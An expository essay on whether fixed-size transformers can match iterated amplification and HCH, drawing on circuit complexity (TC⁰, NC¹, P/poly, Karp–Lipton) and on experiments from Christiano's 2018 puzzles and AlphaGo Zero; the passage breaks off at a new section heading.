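A shuffle, or permutation, rearranges five objects in a row, for example by swapping the first and third and leaving the others in place. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 shuffles, counting the one that changes nothing. The problem is to find where each object ends up after a given list of n shuffles.

One person can find the result of n shuffles by carrying them out one after another, which takes n steps. A tree of people can do it in fewer rounds. The person at the top gives each half of the list to a helper, gets back a single shuffle for each half, and combines the two. With 1,024 shuffles, the tree has ten levels. The task suits iterated amplification very well because each round doubles the length of the lists the system can handle, and no person does anything harder than combining two shuffles.

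A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't do this in one call for lists of every length. The reason involves NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve with at most two inputs per gate and depth at most proportional to log n. NC¹ includes all of TC⁰. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that any problem in NC¹ can be rewritten as a list of shuffles of five objects, with a polynomial increase in length. If threshold circuits of constant depth could combine such lists, they could solve everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

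Barrington's construction relies on the fact that the order of shuffles matters. It uses two shuffles, A and B, chosen so that doing A, doing B, undoing A and then undoing B leaves the objects rearranged. To test whether two statements x and y are both true, it follows these four steps, but includes A and its undoing only if x is true, and B and its undoing only if y is true. If either statement is false, any shuffle that remains is undone immediately, so the objects end up rearranged only if both statements are true.

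With five objects, one can choose A and B so that the leftover rearrangement works as a new A or B. The trick can then be nested to any depth. Each level makes the list four times as long, so a formula whose depth grows with log n becomes a list of polynomial length. With four objects, the leftover rearrangements cancel out after a few levels.

Getting most lists right would be no easier than getting all of them right. One can disguise any list by inserting a random shuffle and its inverse between each pair of neighbours, merging each inserted shuffle with the entry next to it, and adding one more random shuffle at the end. The new list looks random, and undoing the last shuffle recovers the original answer. If a network were right on 60% of random lists, one could disguise a given list many times, run the copies in parallel and take the majority answer. This adds only a constant depth. So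 if the limit holds, a network of fixed depth will disagree with the amplified system on a large share of long random lists, not just on a few contrived ones.

### Whether anyone has proved it

Complexity theorists generally believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but no one seems to have proved it, even though AI systems have recently settled many open problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of OpenAI's results up to October 7, includes a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, but no proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

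On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, explains that the result concerns circuits that build polynomials from variables and constants by addition and multiplication. Such circuits need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a sum of products of entries in a square table. Threshold circuits can work on the individual bits of the entries, so this bound doesn't apply to them.

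P versus NP itself was still open on December 3. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow explains that results of this kind are hard to prove because one would have to show, among other things, that every possible set of weights in a neural network fails at the task. A proof that shuffles are outside TC⁰ would have to rule out every polynomial-size threshold circuit of every fixed depth.

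The belief could also be wrong. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted another standard conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which certain logic problems take exponential time. Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that this had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP then raised it to 96%.

Part of the limit on single calls doesn't depend on any conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal list AI planning, which means finding a series of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal, among the problems a transformer can't solve in one call. In its general form, planning is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Evaluating a uniform TC⁰ circuit takes only logarithmic memory, and computers are known to solve strictly more problems with polynomial memory than with logarithmic memory. Merrill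 and Sabharwal also list solving systems of linear equations, but that result assumes that uniform TC⁰ is smaller than P.

These results all concern exact answers to questions of unlimited length, so they don't rule out that a given network can handle every list of shuffles anyone will ever give it.

### How far a few more layers go

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can recognise any regular language if its number of layers grows in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input. Regular languages are patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading one symbol after another. Lists of shuffles are an example, with one state for each of the 120 possible arrangements. With the same growth in layers, a transformer can also tell whether two points in a network of links are connected.

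They calculate that 32 layers are enough to recognize regular languages on strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. For connections between points, 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. The figure for strings rises by about four layers each time the length doubles. All these figures are guarantees from one particular construction, and a cleverer one might need fewer layers. In experiments, the depth at which training succeeded grew in close agreement with the theory.

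The additional layers in this construction repeat the same block with the same parameters, so the network can follow longer lists without storing anything more. This is strong evidence that storage was not the limit. Making the layers wider instead of adding more would require the width to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the list, unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal.

In iterated amplification, these numbers roughly indicate when the lists of shuffles would become too long for the network. If the amplified system starts with single shuffles and each round doubles the length, a 32-layer network has enough depth for six rounds, which reach lists of 64. The seventh round requires lists of 128, and the construction doesn't guarantee that 32 layers are enough for those. An 80-layer network would have enough depth for eighteen rounds.

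The list of shuffles has one entry for each person at the bottom of the tree, so the network has at least one token per person and can do all their work in parallel. Most questions don't provide that many tokens. A short question that takes a million people to answer has far fewer tokens than people. Adding layers in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length would not be enough for such a question, because the tree can keep growing while the question stays the same.

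### Trading storage for steps

A network can make up for missing layers by storing answers in advance. A list of shuffles has one of 120 possible results, which takes about 6.9 bits to store. There are 120⁴, or about 207 million, lists of four shuffles, so a table of all their results takes about 1.4 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the table fits in a network with a billion parameters. The network could then replace each group of four shuffles with a single shuffle, which saves two doublings, or about eight layers, minus any layers needed for the look-up.

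Saving a third doubling would require a table for lists of eight, with 4.3 × 10¹⁶ entries and about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ parameters. Four ordinary layers would do the same job. Storing answers makes sense for questions that come up often, but the tables grow too quickly for storage to replace computation in general.

People can also make up for limited storage by putting the relevant facts into the question. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can follow instructions in its input exactly if these take the form of a TC⁰ circuit. With suitable notes of polynomial length in its input, it can solve any problem in TC⁰, including the non-uniform ones for which no single program could write out the circuits. But such notes can't take a single call outside TC⁰, because the network still reads them with the same number of layers.

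## What does complexity theory prove about distilling HCH?

Even if the network can grow polynomially with question length, meaning no faster than some fixed power of that length, no training can make it match strong HCH for every way people might split questions. This theorem rests on no conjecture. A similar theorem holds for weak HCH if the designers fix the power in advance. If they can choose a different power for each task, the answer is open, but most complexity theorists would expect the network to fall short. These results allow the network extra layers for longer questions, so they go beyond the TC⁰ limit, which applies to a fixed number of layers.

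### Five classes of problems

Complexity theory sorts yes/no problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with n, the length of the question.

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. An example is whether a list contains the same number twice. Comparing every pair settles it, and a list of 1,000 numbers has only 499,500 pairs.
- PSPACE allows any amount of time but only a polynomial amount of memory. An example is whether the player to move can force a win in Hex, a board game in which two players take turns filling empty cells. A game can't last longer than there are cells, so a program can search through all possible games while storing only one at a time.
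- EXP allows exponential time, meaning 2 to the power of some polynomial in n. An example is whether a given program stops within T steps. T is written in digits, so a 31-digit number is enough to ask about 10³⁰ steps.
- R contains the decidable problems, for which some algorithm always stops with the right answer, however long it takes. An example is whether a statement about whole numbers is true if it uses only addition and logical words, such as "for every x there is a y such that y + y equals x or x + 1". In the worst case, every algorithm for this takes more than exponential time.
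- P/poly contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve, with a separate circuit for each length.

P/poly includes all of P, but Beame (2016) notes in *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy* that it also contains undecidable problems. For example, no algorithm can determine for every n whether program number n ever stops. But if n is written as a row of n ones, there is only one question of each length, so the circuit for that length can have the answer built in.

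P is contained in PSPACE, PSPACE in EXP, and EXP in R. Theorists proved in the 1960s that P and EXP differ. Most theorists believe that P and PSPACE also differ, but no one appears to have proved it.

### A chain of people as a computer

Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* treats the human as an algorithm that can solve exactly the problems in P. The human picks a strategy, which is a rule for what to ask the model and how to turn its replies into an answer. A training method "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, some strategy makes every perfectly trained model answer correctly. In amplification, a perfectly trained model answers each question as the human does with the model's help. Training a model to imitate the human directly accesses only P.

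The proofs use Turing machines, a simple model of a computer that can run any algorithm. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that sits on one cell, and a small number of internal states. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head, writes a symbol, moves the head by at most one cell, and may change its state. It eventually stops and accepts or rejects the input.

To solve a problem in PSPACE with weak HCH, the person at the top writes down the starting state and tape of a Turing machine that solves it and sends them to a helper. Each helper works out one step and sends the updated description to another helper. When the machine stops, the last helper reports the verdict, and everyone above passes it back up. The last helper's answer is right because the machine has stopped. If each helper above works out their step correctly, the answer they pass back is also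 right, and so is the answer at the top.

Each person in the chain only copies a tape of polynomial length and changes one or two cells, but the chain can be extremely long. For example, a machine that counts through all 100-bit numbers takes more than 10³⁰ steps, though its tape fits on two lines of text.

### Asking about one cell at a time

A machine that runs for exponential time can fill exponentially many tape cells, too many to write into a message. Hubinger had avoided this problem for a different training method. A commenter sketched a similar proof for weak HCH, and Hubinger published a full one later in July 2020. In both proofs, people ask questions like "What is in cell j at time i?", with i and j in ordinary digits, instead of writing out the tape.

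In its simplest form, the strategy records each cell's symbol, whether the head is there, and if so the machine's state. The entry for cell j at time i depends only on cells j − 1, j and j + 1 at time i − 1, because the head moves at most one cell per step. So the person asks three helpers about those cells and applies the machine's rule. A helper asked about time 0 reads the answer off the input. The person at the top asks about the cell where the machine writes its answer. Hubinger's version numbers cells relative to the head, so its questions are slightly different.

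For a machine that runs for 1,000 steps, the bottom of this tree has 3¹⁰⁰⁰ people, a number with 478 digits. The people in the tree ask only about a million different questions, because the same cells come up repeatedly. A model of unlimited size could learn the answers by iterated amplification in 1,001 rounds, one time step per round. For a machine that runs for 10³⁰ steps, it would need about 10³⁰ rounds.

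The number of rounds is therefore a separate limit. With polynomially many rounds, weak HCH can solve only problems in PSPACE, because a computer can evaluate a tree of polynomial depth while storing only the path from the top to the current person. Some PSPACE problems, such as deciding who wins from a Hex position, suit such a tree well. Each person can try every move and ask a helper who wins from the resulting position. Each move fills a cell, so the tree is no deeper than the number of empty cells.

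Hubinger proved only that the methods reach at least these classes. For weak HCH, EXP is also the most it can reach if every message must stay within a fixed polynomial length, because there are then only exponentially many possible questions, and a computer can fill in a table of all the answers in exponential time.

### What pointers add

Strong HCH removes the limit on tape length. In Hubinger's proof, a short note represents each cell of the tape and contains the cell's symbol and pointers to the neighboring notes. A helper receives the machine's state, the symbol under the head, and one pointer to each side of the tape. She opens the note she needs, writes a new one for the changed cell, and passes the new pointers on. The amount of work she does doesn't depend on the tape's length.

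The strategy therefore works for every machine that always stops, however much time and memory it uses, so strong HCH can solve every problem in R. It can't solve any problem outside R, because a tree of questions that always ends is an algorithm.

### The objection from physical machines

All these proofs assume an optimal model with unlimited computing power. They count each call the human makes to the model as a single step, however long the answer would take to compute. Complexity theorists often make this kind of assumption. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the classic case, in which a polynomial-time verifier checks any PSPACE computation by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power.

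A commenter under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued that the assumption puts HCH out of reach of any real machine:

1. We can't build physical machines that solve problems outside P.
2. At equilibrium, where the model exactly matches its own amplification, HCH would solve problems outside P.
3. So we can't build a physical machine that implements the equilibrium.

The commenter then questioned arguments for the safety of amplification that depend on this equilibrium.

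When the commenter wrote this, premise 2 depended on the unproven assumption that P and PSPACE differ, as another reader pointed out. The proof for EXP avoids that assumption because P and EXP are known to differ.

Premise 1 drew more disagreement. One reader took the polynomial-time human as an analogy for a real one. Premise 1 would then mean that no machine can solve problems that people can't, which is much less plausible. The reader also noted that people don't fit the class P. They can solve any logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is probably outside P, and they can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P.

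Someone else replied that an ordinary laptop can run exponential-time algorithms, but that they take far too long on all but short inputs. The commenter answered that "can" meant "can in practice". Hubinger wrote that he had assumed what he needed for the proofs, and that one could reasonably read them as analogies for comparing how powerful the methods are in theory.

The objection is right that nobody can build the model in the proofs, but P is the wrong class for a trained network. Developers may spend a huge amount of computation on training and store the results in the parameters, and they can use different networks for long and short questions. P/poly allows for both. If a network has polynomially many parameters and uses each of them polynomially often, its calculation is a polynomial-size circuit, however much computation it took to find the parameters.

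Random sampling doesn't take the network out of P/poly either. Suppose the network answers every question correctly at least two times in three. A majority vote over enough runs brings the chance of error on any question of length n below 1 in 2ⁿ. There are only 2ⁿ such questions, so at least one set of random choices must lead to the right answer on all of them, and a circuit can have that set built in.

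The useful question is therefore whether, for every human strategy, there are polynomial-size networks that give HCH's answers in single calls.

### When the designers fix the size first

Suppose the designers allow n² gates for n-bit questions. For 100-bit questions, each circuit then has at most 10,000 gates. A gate takes two inputs, each of which is a bit of the question or the output of another gate, and applies one of 16 rules to them. Describing a gate takes fewer than 31 bits, so 310,000 bits are enough to describe a whole circuit, and there are at most 2³¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ circuits.

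People in a tree can work out a set of answers that none of these circuits gives:

1. Check how every circuit answers the first question, and choose the answer that fewer of them give. At least half the circuits are now wrong.
2. On the next question, look only at the circuits that have been right so far, and again choose the less common answer.
3. Continue in the same way. Each question eliminates at least half of the remaining circuits, so none is left after 310,001 questions.

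Any later question can get the answer "no". The whole procedure takes exponential time. If the limit is nᵏ gates for some fixed k, the number of circuits is 2 to the power of a polynomial in n, and so is the time needed to check them all. The problem is therefore in EXP, so weak HCH can solve it, but no network within the size limit can once questions are long enough. This holds for any power of n that the designers choose in advance, even n¹⁰⁰.

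Three steps define HCH's answers in this example, so the answers have a very short description. The example confirms that a short description doesn't guarantee that a network can produce the answers in a single call.

The construction also needs long messages. With 10,000 gates, the procedure takes more than 2^310,000 steps, so a question about a particular time step contains a number of about 93,000 digits, or roughly thirty pages. In general, the messages have to be about as long as a full description of the network, which is about two gigabytes for a network with a billion 16-bit parameters. The theorem therefore implies little about weak HCH with messages of a page or two, which is closer to what people usually have in mind.

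### When the size may depend on the task

Designers could also choose the power after seeing the strategy. Weak HCH can solve any problem in EXP if the human follows Hubinger's strategy for that problem. If polynomial-size networks gave the same answers, the problem would be in P/poly. So if polynomial-size networks could match weak HCH for every strategy, all of EXP would be in P/poly.

Polynomial-size networks can match weak HCH for every strategy that keeps messages polynomially long if and only if EXP lies in P/poly. Whether it does is a standard open question in complexity theory. The "only if" direction needs just one strategy, which decides whether a given program stops within T steps, because a fast program can translate every problem in EXP into this one.

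Albert Meyer proved that if EXP lies in P/poly, then EXP equals Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published the result in 1980. Solving a problem at this level is like deciding whether you can win a game in which you make one move, your opponent makes one reply, and a fast program checks who has won. You need a move that wins against every reply. Higher levels of the hierarchy allow more moves, but each level has a fixed number.

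The proof uses the same question that people in the weak HCH tree ask. "What is in cell j at time i?" is in EXP, so by assumption there is a polynomial-size circuit C that answers it. The machine therefore accepts its input exactly if there is a circuit C such that

- C reports "accept" for the cell with the final verdict, and
- for every i and j, C's answer for cell j at time i follows from its answers for the three neighbouring cells at time i − 1, or from the input if i = 0.

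You present the circuit C, and your opponent tries to name a cell and a time at which its outputs are inconsistent. Checking one cell takes little work. If no inconsistency exists, C is right at time 0, therefore at time 1, and so on up to the final result.

Distillation would have to produce exactly the circuit C. The condition on every cell requires this network to give the same answer as a person who asks it three questions and applies the rule, so the network is a fixed point of amplification. If small networks could match weak HCH, finding the result of an exponentially long computation would reduce to presenting the right network and looking for one inconsistency.

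Most complexity theorists don't believe that such a shortcut exists. Beame proves a related theorem of Karp and Lipton about the smaller class NP, which contains the problems whose "yes" answers a fast program can check given a suitable hint. The theorem states that if NP were contained in P/poly, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Because EXP contains NP, polynomial-size circuits couldn't compute weak HCH if some problem in NP needed larger circuits.

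Meyer's theorem also implies that a proof of P = NP would prove that polynomial-size networks can't match weak HCH. If P = NP, a fast program can play the two-move game perfectly, so Σ₂ᵖ equals P. If EXP also lay in P/poly, then by Meyer's theorem EXP would equal Σ₂ᵖ and therefore P, which is impossible.

OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is therefore not a reason to doubt the case against distilling weak HCH. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the result does not establish P = NP. If later algorithms did establish it, the case against distilling weak HCH would become a theorem.

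### Strong HCH needs no conjecture

For strong HCH, people can run the elimination procedure against all circuits with up to n^(log₂ n) gates. This limit eventually exceeds every polynomial. For example, it exceeds n¹⁰ when n is above 1,024, because log₂ n is then greater than 10. When n is about 30 or more, there are enough questions of length n to eliminate every such circuit.

The search now takes more than exponential time, so the strategy for weak HCH doesn't cover it. But the search always ends, so the problem is decidable, and strong HCH can solve every decidable problem. The network must give at least one wrong answer at every sufficiently large input length, whatever polynomial the designers choose and whenever they choose it.

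Better training can't change this, because the argument covers every setting of the parameters. A proof that P = NP couldn't change it either.

### Many calls to a small network

The same limits apply if a person, or a program in her place, consults the network many times before answering. Suppose n is 1,000 and the network for questions of that length has n³ gates, or a billion. If she makes n² calls, or a million, one can build a single circuit with a copy of the network for each call. The copies have n⁵ gates in total. Her own work adds a polynomial number of gates if she works in polynomial time. Later questions can depend on earlier answers, since one copy's output can feed into the next. If some subquestions are longer than n, their networks are larger but still polynomial in size.

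So polynomially many calls to a polynomial-size network can only solve problems in P/poly. The calls can still help a great deal, because circuits with n⁵ gates can solve problems that circuits with n³ gates can't.

Without distillation, each round of amplification would multiply the system's size by n², so after r rounds it would have n^(3+2r) gates. This is polynomial if r is fixed, but it outgrows every polynomial if r increases with n, which is how an unlimited tree gains its power. Distillation brings the network back to n³ gates at the end of every round, so the amplified system has about n⁵ gates in each round.

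### New circuit bounds in late 2026

Proving that EXP is not contained in P/poly requires finding one problem in EXP whose smallest circuits grow faster than every polynomial. The elimination procedure doesn't provide one, because it produces a different problem for each power of n. None of the results that AI systems announced between October and early December 2026 appears to provide one either, though several concern minimum circuit size.

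One of these results is about finding duplicates in a list. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model proved that circuits for this problem must grow at least as fast as n times a power of log n. Earlier bounds for problems of this kind were only linear. The proof was a step in a paper on matrix multiplication that OpenAI published on November 24, and two outside mathematicians later noticed its importance. The bound is still far below the one needed for EXP, and this problem can never supply a bound that exceeds every polynomial, because comparing every pair finds any duplicate in polynomial time.

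The paper's main result is that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This means that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and no method can do substantially better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected proving that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. This is a reason not to rely on old impressions of which bounds are out of reach. But n^2.25 is a polynomial, so the result doesn't separate EXP from P/poly.

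The proofs of VP ≠ VNP from the day before do give lower bounds that grow faster than every polynomial. Aaronson gives the bound in Anthropic's proof as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), which is still less than exponential. As with TC⁰, this bound on algebraic circuits doesn't carry over to the circuits in P/poly. Theorists have long regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, so a proof for ordinary circuits may follow, but it would need further ideas.

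### Questions that people would actually ask

The theorems describe what happens as questions get longer without limit, so they don't determine how well any particular network will perform. A network with n¹⁰⁰ gates for n-bit questions counts as polynomial, but it would need 10²⁰⁰ gates for a 100-bit question, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Conversely, a problem outside P/poly might be easy at every length people ever use.

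These results also concern the worst case. In the example with 10,000 gates, the procedure only ensures that each circuit gets at least one of 310,001 questions wrong. With about 620,000 questions, by the same counting that gave the storage limits, there is a set of answers for which every such circuit is wrong on at least 11% of the questions. The people in the tree can find that set by a longer search. If EXP lies outside P/poly, it also contains problems on which polynomial-size networks do hardly better than guessing on random questions, at least for infinitely many input lengths. Theorists construct these problems by disguising hard questions as random ones, much as one can disguise a list of shuffles.

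The proofs' reliance on artificial strategies is a more serious reason for caution. Nobody would use HCH to run a Turing machine one step at a time or to search for answers that small circuits get wrong. A reader of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* found its proofs less compelling for this reason and didn't expect any of the methods to work that way in practice. The theorems show that there are strategies no small network can match, but a small network may be able to match the strategy a person uses to split an engineering problem into parts.

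Another reader gave the example of estimating how efficient a new wind turbine would be. Suppose people have no good algorithm for this, and a general AI system invents one and runs it. The system has done something people couldn't do, but the problem was always in P, so it never required exponential computation.

If a million people in the tree spend most of their effort on a question finding a good method, a network can learn the method and skip the search, provided the method fits within its parameters and layers. The network has no such shortcut if every new question needs a new search of the same size. We can't use complexity theory to determine in advance how many of the questions people care about are of each type.

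## What happened when a fixed network was trained this way?

Researchers have trained networks of fixed size on small puzzles, Go, arithmetic and mazes, using answers from a stronger system built around the network or from the network itself. On the puzzles, the network did about as well as an identical one trained on correct answers. In Go, it became strong but stayed far weaker than the search it imitated. On arithmetic and mazes, wrong answers built up and halted progress in several runs, but networks of the same size got further once researchers filtered out bad answers. None of these results shows that a network stopped improving because it was too small, although this could be true of the Go network.

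### Five puzzles and a scripted human

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification itself in 2018. In each of their puzzles, the network reads a set of facts and then answers questions about them. At full size, the puzzles were:

- The facts describe one shuffle of 64 objects. Where does a given object end up after k repetitions of the shuffle, for k up to 63?
- The facts define 64 variables. Each is either a number from 1 to 8 or the result of looking up two earlier variables in an 8-by-8 table. What is the value of a given variable?
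- The facts assign −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six bits. What is the sum over all strings that match a pattern such as 0??1??, where each question mark can be either bit?
- The facts describe 64 points and 128 one-way links. How many links does the shortest route from one point to another have?
- The facts describe several separate trees with 64 points in total, and each tree has one labelled point. Which label belongs to the tree that contains a given point?

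A short program split the questions, with no people involved. To find where an object is after 40 repetitions of the shuffle, it queried the network for the object's position after 20, and then for where another 20 repetitions would take an object from that position. The program received correct answers to questions about a single fact, such as where one repetition sends an object, without using the network. It had to build every other answer from the network's outputs. Training began with puzzles of size 8, and the size increased whenever the network matched at least 85% of the amplified system's answers.

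Christiano and colleagues also trained the same network the ordinary way, on correct answers, again gradually increasing the size of the puzzles. Iterated amplification learned to solve all five puzzles and needed at most modestly more training steps than ordinary training. It used about twice as much computation per question because the system had to produce its own training answers. But it needed much less outside help, with between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that splits questions, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training.

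### A small network or a bad teacher

A network can stop improving under amplification because it is too small for the task or because it is learning from poor answers, since each round bootstraps its training answers from those of the round before. Training the same network on correct answers removes the second problem. If the network then learns the task, its policy class contains a good enough policy and training can find it, so any failure under amplification must come from the bootstrapping. If it fails on correct answers too, the bootstrapping isn't needed to explain the failure, because the network may be too small or training may have missed good parameter settings. A larger network or a longer training run would help distinguish these explanations.

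Neither kind of failure appeared in 2018. The result is still informative because errors could have multiplied over several levels of splitting. A question about 32 to 63 repetitions of the shuffle needs five levels. At each level, the network was less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was slightly less accurate than the network was one level down, because it needed several of the network's replies to be correct at once. These are the two sources of error in the recursion e(n+1) ≤ d + k·e(n). However, all the levels trained side by side, so the network kept getting better at the easy questions while it learned the hard ones. The distillation error d could therefore shrink during training instead of staying constant.

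The shuffle puzzle also allows a rough estimate of how close the network came to its limits. Six of its layers read the facts. In each of these layers, every object's entry could look up the entry for the position it has reached so far. The number of repetitions covered would then double with each layer, from up to two after the first to 64 after the sixth. That is just enough for the largest puzzles, though the three layers that handle the question could extend the reach a little. Christiano and colleagues don't report which method the network learned.

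A direct test of the ceiling would have increased the number of objects to 128 or 256, until the network trained on correct answers also failed. If amplification failed at about the same number, capacity would be the likely cause, but if it failed at a much smaller number, the cause would be the bootstrapping.

Christiano and colleagues also noted that the distribution of training questions determines how the network allocates its capacity, so designers have to choose it carefully. It must cover the questions people care about and every subquestion that comes up in answering them. For the shuffle, they gave each of the five levels of splitting an equal share of the questions. If they had picked the number of repetitions, k, at random from 2 to 63, more than half the questions would have come from the hardest level. Only 3% would have been about two or three repetitions, and all the other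 answers depend on those.

An even spread of questions made training stall in the hundred-box example, because every code took up separate room. The same spread did no harm here, presumably because one procedure works for any number of repetitions. The experiment was also easier because the splitting was scripted. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, it therefore gives no evidence on whether people can split interesting real-world tasks or whether a network could learn how they do it.

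### One round of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero went through far more rounds, on a much harder task. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain that each round improved the program only slightly, but that better play gave better games to learn from. The network reads a board position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A round, as Silver and colleagues describe it, works like this:

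1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a possible line of play, favouring moves that the network considers likely or that have turned out well in earlier simulations. The network then evaluates the position at the end of the line.
2. The program counts how often the simulations chose each move and turns the counts into probabilities. A move that looks attractive but leads to trouble ends up with a low probability.
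3. The program plays 25,000 games against itself in this way. It records every position, the probabilities from the search and the winner.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities towards those from the search, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, both with search. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over the production of games.

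For a single position, let π be the search's probabilities and p the network's. Let v be the network's estimate of the result and z the actual result, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over all moves a. The last term discourages large parameters θ. The middle term does the distillation. If the search gives a move a probability of 70% and the network gave it 20%, this term pushes the network's figure up. It is smallest when p equals π, which would mean that the network had learned to predict the search perfectly.

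Silver and colleagues ran the whole process twice, with networks of different sizes. The networks consist of residual blocks, pairs of layers with a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. The parameter counts below are calculated from the layer sizes in the paper, and the number of rounds is the number of games divided by 25,000.

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 days | 40 days |
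| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Parameters | about 23 million | about 46 million |
| Games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Rounds | 196 | 1,160 |

Each network stayed the same size throughout training, so both runs are examples of what a fixed network can do. But the longer run also used the larger network, so we can't tell from these two runs how much the extra size contributed.

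### A gap of 2,130 points

In the 40-day run, the program was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. If the Elo scale holds over so wide a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) rates top human professionals at roughly 3,600 to 3,800. So the distilled network alone was clearly weaker than the best people, while the system that had trained it was far stronger than any of them. Much of what the search found was missing from single calls to the network.

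Part of the gap, though, comes from the longer searches in the tournament that produced the ratings. During training, the program searched for about 0.4 seconds per move, and the network learned to predict the result. In the tournament, the program had five seconds per move, more than twelve times as long. The 2,130-point gap therefore overstates how far the network fell short of the search it was trained to predict.

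A large gap between a network and its search also doesn't mean that the network has stopped learning. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) includes measurements of KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns in a similar way. Search raised the ratings of strong and weak KataGo networks by similar amounts. For the latest network, eight simulations per move added about 325 points, and 512 simulations added about 1,762. A network that still has a lot to learn can therefore be just as far behind its own search as one that has reached its limit. During training, the network and the search can both get stronger while the gap barely changes.

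Between 8 and 512 simulations, each doubling added about 240 points to KataGo's rating. Going from 0.4 to five seconds of thinking time is more than three and a half doublings. AlphaGo Zero may have gained less from each, since returns could diminish in longer searches, but the extra time could still account for several hundred points of the gap.

One detail of the shorter run does hint at a limit on computation. Silver and colleagues were surprised by how late AlphaGo Zero came to understand ladders, sequences of forced moves that can run across the whole board. Beginners learn them early because a person can follow the moves one by one. The network has to work out the result in a fixed number of layers, each of which combines information only from neighbouring points. Information needs 18 layers to cross a 19-line board, and the smaller network's main part had 39. That was evidently enough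 to learn something useful about ladders, but it left little room for following a long sequence step by step.

### Whether the 40-day run had levelled off

Toby Ord (2025) writes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that the longer run ended in a plateau, where the network "could no longer meaningfully improve its predictions of the amplified model". If so, it had reached a fixed point of search followed by distillation, as the argument about fixed-size networks predicts. Ord estimates that this took 1,960 rounds, but he uses the number of games from the three-day run, which would give 196. The 29 million games of the 40-day run give 1,160.

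Silver and colleagues do not claim in their text that the program had stopped improving. In a 2017 online question session, a reader asked whether they had ended the run because of a publication deadline or because the program had stopped improving. David Silver had already written there that AlphaGo was retired and that its people and hardware had moved to other projects, which fits either explanation. Thomas Anthony, who had developed a very similar method, asked whether the search's advantage over the network ever shrank during training. An answer would have been useful evidence on the ceiling, but Silver's reply didn't address the question.

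Even if Ord is right about the plateau, the network's size may not have caused it. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Silver and colleagues lowered it twice early in the run, then kept it constant for the last 2.5 million of the 3.1 million steps. Progress often slows at a constant learning rate and picks up again when the rate falls, because smaller changes let the network settle on a more precise solution. They also used the same number of simulations per move throughout, and more simulations might have given the network better moves to learn from.

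The smaller network could probably have kept improving after its three-day run ended. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, which used the same network design with a somewhat different training procedure, won 60 of 100 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. This corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points, although a score of 60 in 100 games is only two standard errors from an even result. The match doesn't show whether the larger network could have improved further after its 40-day run.

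A recent chess project did run into clear plateaus. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), later training brought smaller and smaller gains, whether the program used 64 or 400 searches per move. It remained roughly 400 Elo points short of the upper end of the range against which the project calibrated it, based on an older version of the chess program Stockfish. The paper names four changes to test next:

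- a much larger network,
- more search during the training games,
- less reuse of each game, and
- a larger store of past games to train on.

Of the four remedies, only a larger network addresses capacity. More search would improve the training targets, and the other two changes would give the network fresher or more varied data. A flat learning curve could result from any of the four problems. The paper recommends comparing the remedies at equal computing cost, since a larger network could otherwise look better only because it used more computation.

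One could settle whether size limited AlphaGo Zero's network by training networks of several sizes on a large, fixed set of positions and their search results until each stopped improving. Size was limiting the original network if the larger networks matched the search much more closely, and something else was if they did no better. The earlier comparison of four network designs also trained them on a fixed set of games, but it compared types of layers and ways of combining the outputs, and used games from the shorter run.

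### Transformers that train on their own answers

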